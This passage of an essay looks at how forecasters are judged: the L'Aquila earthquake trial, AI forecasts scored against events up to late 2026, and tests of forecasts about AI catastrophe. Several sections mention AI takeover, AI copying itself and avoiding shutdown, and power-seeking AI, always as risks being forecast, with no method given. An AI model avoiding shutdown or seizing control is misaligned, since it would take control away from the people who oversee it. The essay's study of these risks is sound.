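Economists who say that missing the 2008 crisis proves nothing about their skill can't cite a few good years as proof of it, because that record is also too short to judge them by. When forecasters' records are too short to show who is more skilled, clients have little reason to prefer any of them to the base rate unless they can check the reasoning themselves.

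### The L'Aquila trial

Judging forecasters by outcome can make the wrong people famous, and it can also do more serious harm. Lerch and colleagues cite a case from Italy as an example of the forecaster's dilemma. In April 2009 an earthquake killed 309 people in and around the city of L'Aquila. Prosecutors charged six scientists and the deputy head of Italy's civil protection department over the advice they had given beforehand. In October 2012 a court convicted all seven of involuntary manslaughter and sentenced each to six years in prison. Italy's Supreme Court acquitted the scientists in November 2015 but upheld the official's conviction, for which an appeal court had already cut the sentence to two years.

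The prosecutors argued that the experts had assessed the risk carelessly and wrongly reassured residents who might otherwise have slept outdoors. The case was not simply about the failure to predict an earthquake, since no scientist can do that reliably. It is fair to ask whether any forecast was careless or falsely reassuring, because calling an event "unlikely" does not rule it out, as saying there is "no danger" does. But a court can answer that only by looking at what the experts knew and said at the time.

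Suppose a damaging earthquake follows one in every 100 swarms of small tremors. Scientists who call a large earthquake unlikely each time are giving good advice, but only the case where a damaging earthquake follows will reach a court. If they recommended evacuation every time to protect themselves, few residents would still leave after dozens of false alarms.

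## How AI forecasts compared with events up to 2026

There is much less evidence about the accuracy of AI forecasts than about that of recession forecasts, but a fair number of AI forecasts reached their target dates in 2025 and 2026. Most forecasters had expected AI to improve more slowly than it did, and they underestimated its progress most in mathematics. Several famous people instead predicted changes that did not happen by the dates they gave.

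### Mathematics

In 2000 the Clay Mathematics Institute, a private foundation, offered $1 million for a solution to each of seven famous problems, the Millennium Prize Problems. By 2025 mathematicians had solved one, the Poincaré conjecture. The other six gave forecasters a convenient test of whether AI could do original work at the highest level.

A survey in December 2024 put such a question to more than 1,000 AI researchers who had published at leading conferences. Their median answer for when AI would solve a problem of this kind was about 2054 (Todd, 2026, *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*). In a 2023 survey from the same series, the median was 27 years, or about 2050 (VentureBeat, *Survey says there’s a 50% chance AI beats humans at all tasks*), so the median forecast had, if anything, moved later.

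The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) asked a similar question in August and September 2025. LEAP is a regular survey by the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI), where Tetlock is chief scientist. Its panel includes computer scientists, economists, industry staff and policy researchers. It also surveys the public and superforecasters, people with top records in past forecasting tournaments, where most questions resolved within about a year. In LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025), the median forecast among 277 experts was a 10% chance that AI would solve a Millennium problem, or substantially help to, by the end of 2027, rising to 20% by 2030 and 60% by 2040. Superforecasters and the public gave similar answers.

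AI solved two of the problems within 15 months. On 8 September 2026, OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) presented a proof that the equations of fluid motion can break down, along with a version in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. On 20 November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers open for more than 160 years. The Straits Times' *Anthropic researcher says AI chatbot Claude solved math’s greatest riddle* (2026) reported that he had found it with the company's model Claude. The survey median was therefore about 28 years too late.

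Even OpenAI was surprised. It had set its system to work on all six open Millennium Prize problems at once, and its researcher Noam Brown said "We didn't expect it to solve any", according to The Pioneer's *OpenAI says its AI has solved the Navier-Stokes Millennium Prize problem* (2026).

The experts behind LEAP's medians disagreed widely. A quarter of them gave at least a 50% chance by 2030, and another quarter gave 10% or less. Those with high forecasts pointed to AI's gold-medal scores at the International Mathematical Olympiad and to a January 2025 statement by Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, that the company was close to solving a Millennium problem, perhaps within a year and a half. Those with low forecasts dismissed such statements as company talk. They argued that Olympiad problems can be solved in an afternoon with known techniques, while a Millennium problem needs new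 concepts that current AI could not produce. Many also pointed out that mathematicians had solved only one of the seven problems in 25 years.

That base rate of one solution in 25 years, or 4% a year, gives nearly the same probabilities as the panel's median forecast for the first two dates. At that rate, the chance of anyone solving a problem would have been about 9% by the end of 2027, 19% by 2030 and 46% by 2040. The match is partly a coincidence, given how much the experts disagreed. But someone who knew only the history of the prize could have made nearly the same forecasts up to 2030.

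### What the questions asked, and whether they have resolved

An expert who gave an event a 10% chance is not proved wrong if it happens, and in this case the question may even resolve "no". The questions about AI and the Millennium problems have quite different requirements.

| Question | Median forecast | What it requires | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Researcher survey, December 2024 | About 2054 | AI solves a long-standing problem "such as" a Millennium one | Met in substance; no formal procedure |
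| LEAP, August–September 2025 | 10% by 2027, 20% by 2030, 60% by 2040 | A report by the Clay Institute, and AI help that a panel of mathematicians judges essential | Open |
| Metaculus, opened 2024 | December 2035 | AI works independently, and a peer-reviewed journal publishes the proof | Open |

*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) gives the exact rules for the LEAP question. For a "Yes", the Clay Institute must credibly report that AI has found a solution, or that people who found one testify to substantial help from AI. Three of five specialist mathematicians must then agree that the AI's contribution was original, important and probably impossible without AI. Without a credible report, the answer is "No".

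Dan Mayland, a superforecaster who also works on LEAP, read this as requiring the institute's formal acceptance. The institute waits at least two years after publication before it accepts a solution, he explains in the Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*. He therefore gave only 2% for 2027, but 40% for 2030 and 80% for 2040, well above the panel.

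On 4 December 2026, the Clay Mathematics Institute's *Millennium Prize Problems Update* (2026) called the announcement of the Riemann proof a moment of "enormous historic significance". It also defended the "unhurried nature" of the institute's evaluation and announced no decision on a prize. The institute's *Millennium Prize Rules* keep its deliberations confidential, so it is unlikely to give much warning of a decision.

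On Mayland's reading, the institute can't accept either proof before late 2028. The 2027 question would then resolve "No" even though AI had solved two of the problems in 2026. Mayland's 2% would get a Brier score of 0.0004 and the panel's 10% would get 0.01, both excellent. But the LEAP rules mention only a credible report of a solution, not a prize. If FRI decides that the December statement is such a report, and the mathematicians agree about the AI's role, the same forecasts will score 0.96 and 0.81.

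The forecasts for 2027 are therefore poor evidence of what forecasters thought AI could do, because those who had read the prize rules had a reason to give low probabilities whatever they expected. The rules matter less for 2030 and hardly at all for 2040. The median expert gave 20% by 2030 and 60% by 2040, so the median forecast probably reached 50% in the late 2030s. That was about a decade too late, a much smaller error than the survey's.

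The Metaculus question *When will AI solve a Millennium Problem?* (2024) is stricter in another way. It requires an AI "operating independently", and Alpöge's part in the Riemann proof may rule that proof out. The Navier–Stokes proof is a better candidate. According to The Pioneer, up to 10,000 copies of OpenAI's system worked on the problems for about 88 hours. But Tristan Buckmaster, a mathematician who had spent nearly a year on related problems with Alpöge, said that OpenAI had begun only after hearing about their work. OpenAI denied that its researchers or agents had seen that work before its release, but could not rule out that anonymised data from the pair's use of its products had helped to train the model. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* (2026) also noted the controversy. The dispute is over who deserves credit and does not affect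 the proof's correctness.

In another question on the same site, *Next Millennium Prize Problem solved by AI*, isinlor (2020) asked whether AI would solve the next one, without setting a date. Forecasters gave this a 38% chance in November 2025. Evidently, some of the doubt about AI was doubt that it would solve a problem before people did.

### Benchmarks, task lengths and revenue

Mathematical prizes are hard to forecast because they depend so much on a committee. Forecasts about benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test questions for AI, are easier to judge. The FrontierMath benchmark contains problems that might each take a doctoral student in mathematics several days, with answers that a computer can check. Murphy and colleagues report that the median LEAP expert expected AI to solve 75% of them by 2030, while the median member of the public expected 50%. Only 23% of experts expected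 a score of 90% or more by then. According to Todd, AI had reached 94% by September 2026.

METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, measures how long a task AI can handle. It times skilled people on a range of software tasks, gives the same tasks to an AI model, and calculates how the model's success rate falls as tasks get longer. The 80% time horizon is the task length, in human working time, at which the model succeeds 80% of the time. A model with a three-hour horizon may finish a three-hour task much sooner than a person would.

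When LEAP asked about this measure in April and May 2026, the longest 80% horizon was 1.5 hours. Experts expected it to reach 3.4 hours by the end of the year, and superforecasters expected 3.5. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that on 8 May, before the survey closed, METR published a figure of 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos. Most of the growth that forecasters expected over eight months had therefore happened in under three weeks.

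| Measure | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath score | Experts: 75% by 2030 | 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro (Hard), a programming benchmark | Experts: 14% in 2026, 33% by the end of 2030 | 33% soon after the survey closed in December 2025 |
| 80% time horizon | Experts: 3.4 hours by the end of 2026 | 3.1 hours by May 2026 |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | Superforecasters: $90 billion by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |
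| Share of work done with AI's help | Most forecasters: 4% by the end of 2025 | 5.7% |

Some of these misses are less impressive than they look. Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports the programming result, but a reader pointed out in the comments that the test had only 15 problems, so the model that reached 33% had solved five. The forecasts about work started from a bad number. LEAP had told its panelists that AI assisted 2% of American work hours in late 2024, but a later version of the source gave a range of 1.6% to 6.6%. A forecast of 4% for the end of 2025 was double the figure panelists had seen, but implied almost no change from the revised range's midpoint of 4.1%.

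Other forecasters did better on the same kind of question. In a survey about AI progress in 2025, the median forecast was that AI would score 40% on FrontierMath by the end of that year, and it scored 40.7%. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* found that the median was also about right on RE-Bench, a test of AI research skills. The median was too low on Cybench, a test of hacking, where the forecast was 62% and AI scored 82%. It was too high on SWE-bench Verified, a set of programming tasks, where the forecast was 88% and AI scored 81%. So forecasters did not consistently underestimate benchmark scores in 2025. The large misses came from forecasts that extended into 2026 or later.

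Todd compared the groups and concluded that superforecasters and the public had underestimated AI most, with AI experts somewhat closer. Leaders of AI companies were slightly too optimistic. Someone who expected their six-month promises to take six to 18 months would have done well. Todd has a stake in this conclusion, having argued in March 2025 that human-level AI by 2030 was a serious possibility. But Todd joined the LEAP panel and reports personal misses, including a forecast of 32% on FrontierMath for the end of 2026 and a 7% chance of a Millennium Prize problem being solved by the end of 2027. Todd's median forecast for AI company revenue in 2026, $225 billion, may turn out too high.

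The evidence for ranking superforecasters below experts is weak. The two groups gave nearly the same answers on most LEAP questions, and in spring 2026 superforecasters expected AI to reach an eight-hour time horizon in 2028, two years earlier than experts did.

Forecasters were about right on the wider economy. Most expected no large effect on GDP or employment by late 2026, and Todd finds none. He had predicted that most of the economy would "continue pretty much as normal for a while". An older analysis by a researcher at Open Philanthropy, a grant-making foundation, found a similar split in a Metaculus tournament, where forecasters underestimated performance on benchmarks but overestimated growth in computing power and, to a lesser extent, economic indicators. A 2025 forecast that AI would change little by 2026 would have been right about jobs but badly wrong about mathematics.

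### AI 2027

In April 2025 the AI Futures Project, a small group led by the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, published *AI 2027*. It is a month-by-month story, whereas most forecasters publish a number for one question. In the story, AI takes over the coding at a leading company early in 2027 and becomes superintelligent by the end of that year. In one of the two endings, AI kills everyone. The project presented the story as plausible, and its members' own median dates were mostly later than the story's.

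*AI 2027* is a story, which makes it hard to score, but it contains many numerical predictions. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (AI Futures Project, February 2026) compared them with events and found that progress had run at about 65% of the predicted pace. At that pace, the developments the story placed at the start of 2027, 21 months after its publication, would arrive after 32 months, in late 2027. The project expected some further slowing, so it put the final rise to superintelligence between mid-2028 and mid-2030.

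OpenAI's annualised revenue had reached about $20 billion, slightly above the scenario's $18 billion. Progress on SWE-bench Verified was well behind the scenario, with a score of 74.5% in mid-2025 against a predicted 85%. AI's speed-up of AI research was also behind, partly because the project had come to think its estimate for early 2025 was too high.

The 65% figure depends on the graders' decision to average the results by category, which they made because 7 of the 15 individual predictions concerned computing power. A plain average of all 15 gives 75%, and the median is 84%. The project rated most of its qualitative predictions as on pace, though it admitted that some had been easy, including one that was already true at publication. One reader objected that the graders put the leading company zero to two months ahead of its rivals without naming the company.

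A second grading in July 2026 found a pace of 70% to 90%, and Kokotajlo used about 75%. But the project had dropped some older predictions, including the mid-2025 benchmark scores, which had been among its worst, so some of the apparent acceleration may come from that change. The July grading also counted misses. For example, the scenario described China merging its AI companies into a national project, which had not happened.

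Kokotajlo and his coauthor Eli Lifland changed their forecasts in both directions. FutureSearch's *AI 2027 Update* (2026) tracks their median dates for the arrival of an AI that can do any coding task as well as a leading company's best engineer, but faster and cheaper. During 2025, Kokotajlo's median slipped to late 2029 and Lifland's to early 2032. In April 2026, both moved about a year and a half earlier, because METR's time horizon was doubling every four months instead of every five and a half, and because new coding models had impressed them. Forecasters who follow the evidence should sometimes reverse direction, though critics could call it indecision, because they should already have made any revision whose direction was predictable.

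FutureSearch, a forecasting company, had contributed a more cautious estimate to the original work. Its review found many parallels between the story and the news, but it moved its estimate only from 2032 to 2031. In one close parallel, the scenario described a model that became a good hacker as a side effect of learning to code, and Anthropic reported the same about Mythos in April 2026. In a loose one, the scenario had the government pushing aside "AI safety sympathizers" at a company, which the review matches to a Pentagon decision to label the whole of Anthropic a supply-chain risk. Some loose matches will turn up by chance when a story with enough scenes is compared with enough news.

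The mathematics behind the dates drew stronger criticism. In 2025 a computational physicist went through the code for the forecast of superhuman coders. One version of the model, to which the forecasters gave roughly 40% weight, assumed that the time horizon would double in 4.5 months and that each later doubling would take 10% less time than the one before. Those periods add up to

4.5 + 4.05 + 3.65 + … = 4.5 / 0.1 = 45 months,

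so the time horizon becomes infinite after 45 months, whether it starts at 15 minutes or at a billionth of a second. The model also treated the 10% as certain, although small changes to it would move the date by years. Lifland accepted some of the criticisms and revised the model. The project itself later found that a graph it had shared showed the wrong curve.

Despite the criticism, the forecast's near-term curve has held up well so far. By early 2026 the measured time horizon was growing at 1.04 times the pace of a central curve from the original model, though at only 0.66 times the pace of the mistaken graph. But the model gives nearly the same date for almost any starting point, so the data can't have contributed much to that date, and the later part of the forecast rests on judgment.

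### Grading individual claims

Famous people's statements about AI are usually less precise than any of these surveys. A fair standard is whether the stated event happened by the stated date, with no credit for being nearly right unless the speaker allowed for a delay. *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (AI Forecast Ledger, 2026), a small website that tracks such claims, had settled five by September 2026 and marked four of them as missed. The table includes three of those four and grades three other claims by the same standard.

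| Claim | Result |
|---|---|
| Geoffrey Hinton, AI pioneer: AI will make radiologists obsolete by 2021 | Missed |
| Dario Amodei, head of Anthropic: AI will write 90% of code by 2025 | Missed |
| Elon Musk: AI will be smarter than any human by the end of 2025 | Missed |
| Demis Hassabis: DeepMind may solve a Millennium problem by mid-2026 | Missed; OpenAI solved one in September 2026 |
| Gary Marcus, AI critic: Eric Schmidt's forecast of AI progress in mathematics is "pure fantasy" | Wrong |
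| President of the Clay Institute, June 2025: AI is "very far away" from saying anything serious about the Millennium problems | Wrong, unless 15 months is very far |

Some misses were worse than others. Hassabis named the wrong company but was only about two months off on the date, far closer than the median LEAP expert. Musk's claim covered every human ability, so success in mathematics a year later does not make it correct. Amodei's claim did not specify whose code counted, which leaves room to defend it, but the defence would be stronger if he had specified this beforehand.

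Marcus was dismissing a forecast by Schmidt, a former head of Google. Todd names Schmidt as one of the few people who predicted AI's progress in mathematics, in July 2025. Marcus gave no probability, but "pure fantasy" implies a low one. If he meant 1%, someone who said 10% gave the outcome ten times the probability he did. The sceptics' error was therefore at least as serious as Amodei's or Musk's, but a list of bold predictions will never include it. All five claims that the ledger had settled were predictions of rapid progress, so it could show excessive optimism but not excessive doubt.

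Whether the fourth miss in the ledger counts as a miss depends on the grader. In that prediction, Sam Altman of OpenAI said that AI agents, which carry out tasks by themselves, might join the workforce in 2025. *AI 2027* made nearly the same prediction, that AI would "function more like employees" that year, but the AI Futures Project graded it as fairly accurate, citing the rapid growth of Anthropic's coding agent. Neither Altman nor *AI 2027* specified how many agents would have to be working, or how much work they would have to do, for the prediction to count as correct.

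### Who published corrections

People who forecast for a living or had joined a panel corrected themselves in the most detail. The AI Futures Project published its misses along with its hits, FutureSearch changed its date, and Todd called the 7% estimate for a Millennium problem "woefully off". FRI wrote in its report on the programming benchmark that the median expert was probably underestimating progress by a wide margin, as experts and superforecasters had done in its earlier Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. Hinton told the *New York Times* in 2025 that he had spoken too broadly about radiologists and had been wrong about the timing but not the direction.

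Very little is known about how any of this affected the forecasters' audiences. Hinton won a Nobel Prize in 2024, three years after his deadline for radiologists, but he won it for research on neural networks rather than for forecasting, much as the IMF kept its standing because it lends money. Almost a million people visited the *AI 2027* website within a few weeks, by the project's own count, but there seems to be no similar figure for how many read the grading. Nobody seems to have tested whether seeing a correction changed readers' trust in the forecaster.

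A commenter on *Introducing LEAP* objected that FRI had reported a 23% chance of "rapid" progress by 2030, when the question asked what share of panelists would choose that description.

### A break, or a trend that forecasters expected to fade

Whether 2026 was a discontinuity depends on which past period's trend a forecaster extended. METR's 80% time horizon was about 15 minutes in early 2025. METR's horizons had doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025, but about every three and a half months in the last year of that period.

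| Doubling time | Predicted horizon 14 months later |
|---|---|
| 7 months (long trend) | 1 hour |
| 5 months (in between) | 1 hour 45 minutes |
| 3.5 months (recent trend) | 4 hours |

The Mythos preview, which Anthropic announced in April 2026, reached 3 hours and 6 minutes. METR had since revised its set of tasks, so the comparison is rough, but the result is much nearer to the recent trend than to the long one. Todd says that in early 2025 nobody could tell whether the faster trend would last, and that many of Todd's own forecasts fell halfway between the two trends. Those forecasts were reasonable because growth that speeds up for a year often slows again, and METR had warned that the recent gains might be a one-time boost.

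Todd, and probably others, also made the arithmetical mistake of expecting benchmark scores to rise by the same number of points each time. If progress doubles low scores, a rise from 2% to 4% is equivalent to one from 10% to 20%, so a forecaster who keeps adding two points will fall further behind each year.

Time horizons and benchmark scores appear to have kept rising fast in 2026, although forecasters expected the trend to slow. Economists make a similar error when they expect growth to return to normal, but they are usually too optimistic, while the AI forecasters were too cautious.

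Mathematics is a stronger candidate for a real break. Extending the history of the Millennium problems gave a badly wrong forecast, as the definition requires. Extending the progress of AI gave a better one, but only of the general direction. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath* page on open problems notes that AI still struggled with high-school mathematics in mid-2024 and was solving problems meant for top experts by the end of 2025. Epoch AI thought AI would probably soon solve problems that no human had solved, but this did not imply that it would resolve the Riemann hypothesis within a year. Todd had seen the same progress and still expected a gap between answering hard questions with known answers and having new ideas.

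The signs were hard to interpret even close to the event. On 12 August 2026, Howlett's *No, Anthropic’s AI didn’t just solve math’s hardest problem* accurately reported that Claude had made significant progress on a problem related to the Riemann hypothesis but had not proved the hypothesis. The proof came 100 days later.

These dozen misses should count as fewer separate failures, because one mistake could explain several of them. A forecaster who expected the faster trend to fade would have been too low on FrontierMath, on time horizons and probably on revenue. The evidence against the cautious forecasters is therefore stronger than a single missed recession would be, but weaker than the number of questions suggests. They had changed their views only a little by spring 2026, before the largest results in mathematics. Among LEAP participants who rated AI's future importance in both mid-2025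 and spring 2026, 74% stayed within one point of their earlier forecast, on a scale that runs from a minor invention to one as significant as the rise of humans. The median expert still expected 2050 to be the year when most of the panel would agree that AI could outperform skilled professionals at nearly all non-physical work, if that happened this century.

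## The case for judging AI forecasters on near-term questions

AI forecasters can be held to account before the event that matters most. Someone who expects AI to cause a catastrophe within ten years should also expect certain things to happen within two, and other people can check whether they do. The forecaster breaks the distant claim into dated steps and gives each a probability. Someone else records the forecasts, scores every one that resolves, and publishes all the results.

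*Beware boasting about non-existent forecasting track records*, a 2022 post, argues that a track record is worth citing only if the forecasts were recorded beforehand, unambiguous, numerical and numerous. The post criticises Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the first writers to warn of extinction from AI. He had mocked forecasters on Metaculus for changing their minds slowly, but had published no comparable forecasts of his own.

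The post also argues that short-term questions can help test long-term judgment, despite the common excuse that they can't. Perhaps nobody can forecast AI thirty years ahead, but anyone who can is more likely to be among those whose three-year forecasts were well calibrated. Poor calibration on three-year questions is therefore a reason to distrust someone's long-term forecasts, even if good calibration proves little. This applies equally to people who warn of disaster and people who dismiss the risk.

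Forecasts on short-term questions can be quite accurate. EconoTimes' *Study Finds Collective Forecasts Tracked Outcomes Across 12 Domains* (2026) describes an analysis of about a million resolved questions on four platforms. Events generally happened about as often as forecast, though the forecasts were biased in some of the most consequential areas.

### Choosing questions that bear on catastrophe

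Someone can be excellent at forecasting benchmark scores without knowing anything useful about extinction, so the choice of questions matters. *Conditional Trees* (McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2024) tested a way of finding good questions. A conditional tree starts from a final question, in this case whether AI will reduce the human population below 5,000 before 2100, and works back to earlier events that would make that outcome more or less likely.

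FRI interviewed 21 experts and three superforecasters for about an hour each. Interviewers asked each person for their probability of extinction, then for events that had at least a 10% chance of happening and would change that probability a lot. Question writers turned the answers into 75 questions with fixed criteria. Eight superforecasters then estimated the probability of each event and how much a yes or a no would change their probability of extinction.

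A question is valuable if its answer is likely to move the final estimate a long way. An event that would greatly change the estimate but is very unlikely to happen scores low. The Forecasting Research Institute gives two examples in its summary of *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, a related project. The last row follows from the institute's numbers.

| | Worried forecaster | Sceptical forecaster |
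|---|---|---|
| Chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100 | 25% | 1% |
| Chance that the near-term event happens | 20% | 20% |
| Chance of catastrophe if it does | 6.2% | 3.37% |
| Chance of catastrophe if it doesn't | 29.7% | 0.41% |
| Share of the uncertainty that the answer removes | 5% | 9% |

The last row comes from the log score. At 25%, the worried forecaster's expected score on the final question is 0.25 ln 0.25 + 0.75 ln 0.75 = −0.562. Once the near-term question resolves, the expected score will be −0.232 if the event happened and −0.608 if it didn't, which averages 0.2 × (−0.232) + 0.8 × (−0.608) = −0.533. Knowing for certain whether the catastrophe will happen would raise the score to zero. The near-term answer therefore raises the expected score by 0.029 out of a possible 0.562, or about 5%.

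McCaslin and colleagues used this kind of percentage to compare their questions with the most popular AI questions on two forecasting platforms.

| Question | Origin | Share of uncertainty removed |
|---|---|---|
| AI causes large-scale deaths and the response is ineffectual, by 2050 | Interviews | 6.34% |
| AI systems deprive many people of money, votes or free movement, by 2030 | Interviews | 3.55% |
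| Revenue from deep learning, by 2030 | Interviews | 1.68% |
| Developers have to disable an AI that seeks power, by 2050 | Interviews | 1.59% |
| A well-known bet on whether AI will pass a Turing test | Platform | 0.27% |
| New restrictions on computing power | Platform | 0.13% |

Among questions that resolve by 2030, those from the interviews were on average nine times as informative as the popular ones. This helps anyone designing a test, but the result comes from only eight people, who made some of their forecasts in a minute or less. It also depends on how much they expected each event to change their views, and people may change their minds less than they predict.

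Even the best question removed only about a sixteenth of the uncertainty, and it resolves "yes" only after AI has killed a great many people. Questions tend to become more informative as they get closer to the catastrophe, which makes them less useful as early tests. FRI has opened some of the questions to the public. Metaculus' *Conditional Trees* (2024), a series that closes in July 2100, lists the extinction question, four of the indicators, and forecasts of extinction conditional on each indicator.

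### Two forecasts from November 2026

Paul Christiano heads the Alignment Research Center and recently joined the board of OpenAI's foundation. On 9 November 2026, he opened a lecture series in Toronto by warning of a "high risk" of an AI takeover within three years. He meant that AI systems pursuing goals would control what happens on Earth, and a person trying to stop them would be as powerless as someone trying to stop the American military. According to *Driverless* (Wells, 2026), Christiano found it hard to say what "high" meant, but put the chance at "something like a coin flip" if development continues as fast as possible.

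In an interview that Patel (2026) published as *Paul Christiano*, Christiano said the risk of AI takeover in the next year was "more like a 10% risk than a 1% risk". He also said there was perhaps a one-in-three chance of superintelligence within a year if the industry did not slow down. Constantin (2026) reported his remarks under the headline *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*. But 4% is also proportionally closer to 10% than to 1%, so anyone who wants to score Christiano's forecast should first ask him for a number.

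Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, is more doubtful. Later that month, he debated Kokotajlo about an intelligence explosion, in which AI speeds up AI research and the resulting AI speeds it up further. *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026) summarises Erdil's view as a chance of around 20% that this will produce AI more competent than any human expert before 2029. Kokotajlo put the chance above 50%. In the debate itself, Erdil said "maybe" 10–20% over the next three years. The two versions of Erdil's estimate have different deadlines, and an explosion in mid-2029 would meet only the second.

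Both men's views can be broken into the same steps. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dwarkesh Patel's November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*, quotes Christiano's main short-term worry, which is that companies are automating AI development and that this will rapidly increase the amount and quality of research. Christiano thinks people would quite likely lose control at some point in that process. The probabilities below are invented, although the second column is chosen to match Erdil's 20%. The third column belongs to an imaginary forecaster more sceptical than Erdil.

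| Step | Forecaster like Christiano | Forecaster like Erdil | Firmer sceptic |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. By the end of 2027, METR or a similar group finds that AI matches a leading company's researchers on month-long projects | 80% | 50% | 30% |
| 2. If so, by the end of 2028 AI beats the best human experts in nine out of ten fields on a list chosen today | 60% | 40% | 20% |
| Both steps | 48% | 20% | 6% |
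| 3. If both happen, AI takes over by November 2029 | 80% | 10% | 5% |

If the first two steps happen, the likelihood ratio between the first forecaster and the firmer sceptic is (0.8 × 0.6) / (0.3 × 0.2) = 8, which is substantial evidence from two questions. The ratio between the first forecaster and the one like Erdil is only 0.48 / 0.20 = 2.4, so reaching odds of 20 to 1 would take four independent results of that strength.

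The same table can count against the first forecaster. If AI fails to match the researchers by the end of 2027, the result favours the forecaster like Erdil by 0.50 / 0.20 = 2.5 to 1. If the first step happens and the second doesn't, the result barely favours either forecaster, since they gave that combination 32% and 30%.

Erdil also made predictions for 2027 that are easier to check. He expects AI that can beat any video game on Steam, an online games shop, and control robots to do simple physical tasks, such as folding laundry, at about human speed. A judge could test the first prediction on 50 games drawn at random on a fixed date. This would help show whether Erdil is well calibrated, but probably not whether he or Kokotajlo is right about superintelligence. Kokotajlo expects faster progress, so he presumably expects these things too. If Erdil gave the games prediction 90% and Kokotajlo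 gave it 95%, a success would favour Kokotajlo by less than 1.1 to 1.

Christiano's 50-50 forecast applies only if AI development continues at full speed, and he hopes governments will slow it down. If they do, the forecast would go untested, like any conditional forecast whose condition isn't met, unless he had also estimated the chance of a slowdown and the risk of takeover if one happens.

### The step from capable AI to catastrophe

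Scoring forecasters on the first two steps doesn't test their forecasts of the third. Suppose two forecasters both give the first two steps probabilities of 80% and 60%, but one thinks takeover would then be 80% likely and the other thinks it would be 1% likely. They put the overall chance of takeover by this route at 38% and 0.5%, yet they will get the same score on every question that resolves before the third step.

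Years without a takeover also do little to separate forecasters. One year without a takeover favours someone who gave it a 1% chance that year over someone who gave it 10% by only 0.99 / 0.90 = 1.1 to 1. Three years of full-speed development without a takeover would favour someone who said 1% for that period over someone who said 50% by about 2 to 1.

Real forecasters disagree most about this last step. In a small pilot survey, METR and FRI asked eight experts on AI forecasting and ten superforecasters how likely AI progress was to become three times as fast before 2029. They measured progress by how much extra computing power would have brought the same improvement without better algorithms. The median expert gave the speedup a 20% chance and the median superforecaster 8%. When the forecasters assumed that AI could do better than human researchers on open-ended, month-long projects, the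 medians moved to 20.5% and 18%. One near-term result would therefore remove most of the disagreement between the two groups.

It would not settle what happens next. METR also asked about extreme events, such as disasters on the scale of COVID-19 and a halving or doubling of the world's energy use in a year. The experts' median probability was above 18% for every event, and the superforecasters' was below 0.5%. The gap remained even when both groups assumed a tenfold acceleration. Superforecasters thought physical obstacles and human intervention would prevent such extreme effects. With so few participants, the exact figures are unreliable, but the two gaps differ greatly in size.

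FRI had found much the same in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*. In April and May 2023 it brought together 11 people who were worried about AI and 11 who were sceptical, nine of them superforecasters. The project was an adversarial collaboration, in which opponents work together to find out why they disagree. The participants spent eight weeks reading, arguing and looking for questions that would resolve by 2030 and whose answers would change their minds. The median sceptic put in 80 hours and the median worried participant 31.

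The worried group's median chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 fell from 25% to 20%, and the sceptics' rose from 0.10% to 0.12%. Existential catastrophe here included a permanent collapse of civilisation as well as extinction. Of the six worried participants who lowered their estimates, three attributed the change to the attention that politicians and the public had begun to pay to AI risk, rather than to the discussions.

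One of the best questions the groups found was whether METR or a similar organisation would discover dangerous abilities in AI, such as copying itself and avoiding shutdown. The sceptics would worry more if the answer was yes, and the other group would worry less if it was no. The Forecasting Research Institute expected the answer to narrow the gap between a typical pair of opponents from 22.7 percentage points to 21.5, or by about 5%. Many popular topics, including AI's near-term economic effects and progress in many of its abilities, did worse.

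The groups could summarise each other's arguments well, so misunderstanding probably wasn't the main problem. They also agreed that AI would probably outperform people in most economically important work by 2100, with medians of 90% for the sceptics and 88% for the worried group. Over the next thousand years, the sceptics gave a 30% chance of severe harm from AI and the worried group gave 40%. But the sceptics expected slower change. Their median date for AI to displace humans as the main force shaping the future was 2450, compared with 2045 for the worried group. A test that ends in 2030 can do little to settle whether that change will take decades or centuries.

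### Whether near-term skill carries over

Even if nobody can test the last step directly, people might trust the forecasters who did best on the earlier ones. In *Improving judgments of existential risk*, Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022) proposed a new generation of forecasting tournaments that would hold forecasters strictly accountable for short-term accuracy. FRI's Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT), held from June to October 2022, provides the main evidence on whether short-term accuracy is a guide to long-term judgment.

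The XPT had 169 participants, some of them superforecasters and the rest mostly experts on AI, climate change, nuclear weapons or pandemics. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, they went through four stages and had incentives to forecast accurately and to write arguments that made other people's forecasts more accurate. Some bonuses also depended on how well they predicted one another's answers.

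The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* reports that the median expert gave a 6% chance of human extinction by 2100 from any cause, while the median superforecaster gave 1%. The two groups disagreed most about AI. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) adds that four months of discussion did not materially change either group's views. A commenter on the announcement pointed out that 51% of experts dropped out, compared with 19% of superforecasters, so the experts who stayed may have been unusual.

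By 2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had resolved. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probabilities each group had assigned to four AI results.

| Result | Superforecasters | Experts | Likelihood ratio in the experts' favour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH, a set of competition problems | 9.3% | 21.4% | 2.3 |
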